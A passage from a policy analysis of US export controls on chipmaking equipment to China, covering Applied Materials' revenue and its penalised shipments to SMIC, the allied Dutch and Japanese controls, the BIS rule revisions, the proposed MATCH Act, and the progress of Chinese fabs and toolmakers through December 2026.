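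Later rules account for part of it. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in November 2025 that several rule changes over the previous year had shrunk the market open to the company in China (MarketBeat, 2025). Parameter's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Stock Slides on China Demand Warning Despite Strong Quarterly* reported that controls had blocked $110 million of shipments in one quarter, until the government temporarily reversed course, and that wider restrictions could cost Applied $600 million in fiscal 2026.

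Stockpiling would also produce a dip like this, because a fab that bought early has less to buy later. So would a switch to Chinese machines, which Beijing was encouraging. In February 2025 KLA's China revenue was largely holding up while Applied's and Lam's were falling, and an analyst quoted by Lim attributed this to the lack of a Chinese alternative to KLA's measuring tools. If American rules alone had driven the decline, KLA's China revenue should have fallen more than it did, unless those rules happened to spare its products.

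By then, AI was making up for weaker sales in China. Applied Materials (2025) reported record revenue of $28.37 billion for fiscal 2025, its sixth consecutive year of growth, and credited investment in AI. Revenue rose another 21% to $34.45 billion in fiscal 2026, as Kwon reported in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). Revenue in the last quarter of that year was 53% higher than a year earlier, and Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributed this to AI-driven demand. The increase for fiscal 2026, about $6.1 billion, was more than twice the most Applied had expected to lose to the October 2022 rule.

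The early losses can be attributed to the October 2022 rule with the most confidence, because they came before YMTC's listing and the memory slump made the rule's effect harder to isolate. For Applied, they were $280 million in October 2022 and a forecast $490 million in the following quarter. The rule could have caused only the part of the 2023 and 2024 surge that came from buyers rushing to purchase before the next rule, because China was already trying to build up its chip industry.

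### Foreign rivals and research budgets

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that under the US-person rule, foreign companies would earn what Americans gave up. The same complaint applies to machine sales. The lost revenue would also have paid for research into the American toolmakers' next machines.

Applied took this threat seriously, as the investigation of its shipments to SMIC shows. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's order, an Applied manager wrote in January 2021, while the company was waiting for licences, that several competitors were "knocking on their door" and telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in ion implanter sales if SMIC went elsewhere, and estimated the total cost of losing SMIC at more than $1 billion a year. It went ahead with the shipments through South Korea.

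According to the order, Applied made 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, and attempted another in July 2022, without the licence that SMIC's place on the Entity List required. An earlier attempt, in November 2020, violated the licence requirement in a letter BIS had sent Applied that September. The October 2022 rule did not apply to any of these because BIS had not yet issued it.

Applied admitted the conduct. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and about 0.9% of Applied's fiscal 2025 revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that Applied pays the penalty and completes two audits. BIS says the managers responsible no longer work at Applied.

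The best evidence that foreign rivals gained comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to Chinese customers already on a US restriction list fell by 56%, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such customers more than tripled. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. US law did not require either company to get a licence for most of these sales.

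The $2.98 billion is a poor measure of lost American business, because no American company makes a competing lithography machine. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied, Lam and KLA, but even if all of its $1.23 billion had otherwise gone to them, it would have added only a little over 2% to their combined revenue of roughly $52 billion. The American companies were also selling freely to Chinese customers that were not yet on a list. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from Chinese companies that had been restricted by February 2025, compared with 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

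Several executives have themselves answered the complaint by saying that the world needs a certain number of chips, so if China cannot make them, someone else will buy the machines. Hill expected any advanced demand lost in China to reappear there in another form or move to another country. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that "it doesn't matter that much" to KLA where its customers build. In the short run, the toolmakers also had more orders than they could fill, and S&P Global expected them to redirect machines to other buyers. Applied's unfilled orders were a record $19 billion.

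This reply works better for customers that can choose to invest outside China, which are the companies Wallace was talking about. Samsung can do that, but SMIC in practice cannot. Demand also moves abroad only if the Chinese fab can't get the machine elsewhere. If Tokyo Electron sells it an equivalent, the fab still makes its chips and the American company loses the sale. The committee therefore wants Japan and the Netherlands to match the American controls. On Chinese toolmakers, it argues that Beijing set out to replace foreign machines in 2015, long before the controls, and would keep trying whatever Washington did.

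The warning about research budgets has little support so far. Applied spent about $2.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2022, or 11% of its revenue. At that ratio, losing the full $2.5 billion of sales would have cut the research budget by about $270 million. But Applied's total revenue kept growing. Applied might have grown faster and spent more on research with the Chinese sales it gave up, but the AI boom has made any such shortfall hard to detect.

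## Revisions to the equipment rule and the progress of Chinese fabs, 2023 to December 2026

The October 2022 rule left Chinese chipmakers several lawful ways to keep buying equipment. They could order Dutch or Japanese machines, equip buildings that stayed under the rule's thresholds, or buy ordinary American etchers for their older production lines. The US government spent much of the next four years trying to block these purchases.

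### YMTC's listing and the allied controls

In December 2022 BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, citing a risk that it would pass goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, which were already listed. The October rule had covered only the buildings that housed YMTC's most advanced production. After the listing, a supplier needed a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to any YMTC building. A Japanese machine with little US content still needed no US licence.

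Japan and the Netherlands could close that gap under their own laws. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for some deposition tools and for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. DUV machines are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML has never shipped to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The most capable DUV machines are immersion models, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

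The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled particular types of machine and did not copy section 744.23, the American control on anything bound for an advanced fab. A Japanese tool that was not on Japan's control list could therefore still go to an advanced Chinese fab, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service the machines there.

### The rules of October 2023 and December 2024

In October 2023 BIS deleted entry 3B090 and moved the deposition machines it covered into two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002. It also added etchers, lithography machines and other tools that 3B090 had left out, which brought the American list closer to the Japanese and Dutch ones. Exporters needed a licence to send the newly listed etchers to any fab in China, even one making only mature chips.

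The revision also included two ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, that the Dutch controls did not cover. For machines of this precision going to an advanced Chinese fab, BIS cut the usual 25% limit on controlled US content to zero, unless the exporting country had its own export controls on them. The Netherlands took over licensing for both models in September 2024.

American toolmakers also build machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and South Korea has its own toolmakers. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to machines from these factories with two foreign direct product rules. One applies to listed types of advanced equipment going anywhere in China, and the other to a wider range of equipment going to certain fabs on the Entity List. A foreign-made machine can fall under either rule if it contains a chip made with US technology, as nearly every modern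 machine does. But BIS exempted machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, so toolmakers in the first two, the most important foreign suppliers, stayed under their own governments' rules.

The December rule also redefined advanced DRAM. The original test was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, which companies can measure in different ways. BIS replaced it with tests of memory cell area (less than 0.0019 square micrometres) and chip density (more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). The area limit corresponds to the old threshold, because a standard DRAM cell occupies about six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

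Six weeks later BIS tightened both limits, to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. By the same arithmetic, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. The change mattered for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, examined a 16-gigabit CXMT chip of about 67 square millimetres. Its density is about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre (16 ÷ 67), which is under the December limit but over the January one.

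### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. In October 2022 BIS gave all three companies one-year authorisations to keep supplying these fabs. It then made the two Korean companies "validated end users" in October 2023 and TSMC in 2024. This status had no expiry date and let suppliers ship approved items to the named sites without individual licences.

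In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from the Korean fabs at the end of the year, and did the same for TSMC. BIS said it would license what the existing fabs needed to operate, but not expansion or upgrades. All three companies then received annual licences for 2026. They again need yearly permission, as in 2022, so an owner planning a five-year investment cannot know whether it will be able to equip the fab in the later years.

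### Equipment rules in 2026

The headline of an undated V³ News entry, *Commerce imposes new semiconductor export controls on China*, suggests that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules again. The entry does not identify a regulation, so it is weak evidence that the equipment rule changed in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a large rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November. It requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for AI chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. BIS's summary of the rule lists no changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment.

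One part of the new rule affects fabs outside China. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips, and a fab must overcome that presumption to export them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This limits what a fab in Taiwan can make for a Chinese designer, but not which machines SMIC can buy. SMIC could gain customers if designers who lose access to foreign fabs turn to Chinese ones.

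### The MATCH Act

The larger proposed change to the equipment controls is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the US Senate on 13 April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. The Commerce and State Departments would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law and, within 60 days, list the machines and fabs to control. If an ally missed the 150-day deadline, the departments would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security. Commerce would then have to apply US controls to that country's machines.

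The bill's controls on "covered" equipment apply to all of China. At a minimum, this equipment includes every immersion DUV machine, cobalt deposition tools and "cryogenic" etchers, which work at very low temperatures. Officials would add any other tool unless Chinese companies could meet 75% of demand with tools of comparable quality. A tool counts as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside China would be as willing to use it as the market leader's.

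Other provisions apply to every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, including those making mature chips. They also cover the facilities of Chinese toolmakers and of many affiliates and partners. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying machines for an older fab and later moving them to a more advanced one. The 2022 rule already required a licence for such a move, but BIS could enforce it only if it found out.

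The bill's other big change concerns servicing, which it defines to include installation, repair, software updates, remote troubleshooting and training. Under the Senate text, if Japan had not aligned its controls with those of the US, a Japanese engineer would need a US licence to repair a Japanese etcher in a Chinese 14 nm fab, and Commerce would have to refuse it.

Representative Baumgartner offered a milder version in the House, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

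| | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, to be refused | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Chinese tools that would exempt a foreign one | Comparable, and enough for 75% of demand | Comparable, and made in high volume |
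| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text also suggests that Commerce could control foreign machines by restricting essential components already under US jurisdiction, or by removing the licence exemptions that allied countries now have.

Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that remain foreign-owned, provided neither the owner nor its parent is Chinese. New fabs would not qualify. That may be why *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) expects Samsung and SK Hynix to have trouble equipping expansions and upgrades, and treats the wording of the exemption as decisive. The article adds that both companies could still gain, because the bill would also hold back CXMT and YMTC.

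### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The bill's backers argue that American companies already face bans that their foreign competitors do not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced logic chips by "multi-patterning", or building up one fine layer from several coarser exposures. It argues these machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

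That forecast is uncertain. YMTC lost its American support engineers in October 2022, but TechInsights' later work shows that the company went on to make more advanced chips. Lithography machines may be harder to maintain without outside help, since no Chinese company offers an equivalent to ASML's best immersion machines, but Chinese fabs would also have at least 150 days to stock up on parts and get training. The Senate text would require officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

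ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the act would also prevent a future president from lifting the controls alone. BIS, by contrast, can reverse its own rules quickly. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, and in November it announced a one-year suspension of that change.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. The government would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). By 4 December Prime Minister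 Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes him with approval and accuses Washington of dictating to sovereign states. It also cites Chinese regulations from April 2026 that allow countermeasures against such foreign laws. A toolmaker could therefore face American penalties for servicing a machine and Chinese penalties for refusing.

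ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates a 10% cut in ASML's expected 2028 revenue, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. If China's share of revenue stayed at its 2026 level, that would be about half of ASML's Chinese business.

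By 5 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had kept the 150 days but softened the servicing ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get US permission to service restricted machines. How much this helps ASML depends on how readily Commerce grants permission.

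Congress was aiming for a final vote before its year-end recess. If the President signed the bill on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027.

### Chips from SMIC, YMTC and CXMT

SMIC was making 7 nm-class chips before the October 2022 rule. TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. In September 2023 it found another in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which showed that SMIC could supply a mass-market product. In December 2025 it identified a denser SMIC process in a newer Huawei phone, but this was still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei kept releasing processors in 2026, and People's Daily Online reported on its Kirin 9050 Pro in September, but such launches do not show how many working chips each wafer yields.

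TSMC moved from 7 nm to 5 nm in about two years and started volume production at 2 nm in late 2025. SMIC took more than three years to get from its first known 7 nm chip to a process that still fell short of 5 nm. A likely reason is that SMIC lacked EUV machines and had to rely on multi-patterning, which adds steps, cost and chances for error. But the Netherlands had blocked EUV exports to China since 2019, so the October 2022 rule cannot be the only cause of the delay.

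SMIC's output of AI chips is hard to measure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was judging his own agency's policy and did not publish a method. Huawei's sales are not a reliable measure either, because TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI products. Some of the chips Huawei sold therefore show a failure to control foreign fabs rather than progress at SMIC.

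YMTC's record is clearer. Its chips had 32 layers in 2018, when its rivals' had more than 90. TrendForce estimated that YMTC had reached 232 layers by late 2022, but warned that the controls could reopen the gap. In early 2025 TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 294 layers, about 270 of which stored data, when SK Hynix had just started producing a 321-layer chip. YMTC had therefore stayed close to the leading chipmakers in design, despite the equipment rule, its Entity Listing and the loss of its American engineers. Layer counts do not measure its costs or how many wafers it could make, which a shortage of machines would affect first.

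CXMT also advanced. A TechInsights examination published in January 2025 showed that it was making DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, although its chips were less dense than those of the leading memory makers. The old 18 nm threshold may have helped, because CXMT could buy American tools for any production it kept just outside the limit.

### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Naura's revenue rose from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. The revenue of AMEC, a Chinese maker of etchers, rose from 4.7 billion to 9.1 billion over the same period. People who think the controls backfired can point to these figures, since a fab that might lose its American supplier has a strong reason to try a Chinese one.

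But both companies had grown at least as quickly before the rule. Between 2020 and 2022 Naura's revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 and AMEC's by 2.1, compared with 2.0 and 1.9 over the next two years. These figures do not show that the October 2022 rule accelerated Chinese toolmaking, but they do not rule it out, because growth normally slows as a company gets larger and the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC from 2019 and 2020 had already given Chinese fabs reason to worry.

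Chinese fabs still depended heavily on foreign machines two years after the rule. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, put equipment spending in China at $49.6 billion in 2024. The five big foreign toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services there that year, which leaves about a quarter for all other suppliers. That quarter is only a rough guide to Chinese toolmakers' share, because it includes sales by smaller foreign suppliers, while counting services in the $38 billion makes it too small.

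Beijing has since pushed chipmakers harder to buy Chinese equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that the authorities were requiring them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions where no suitable tool existed. The policy guarantees Chinese toolmakers customers and experience in working fabs, even where their machines are worse than foreign ones. It is better evidence for Dassen's argument than the revenue figures are, though Beijing had set out to replace foreign machines years before the controls.

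China has made the least progress in replacing foreign equipment in lithography. Reuters also reported that month that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, Chinese fabs will need ASML's immersion machines, and people who can maintain them, for several more years.
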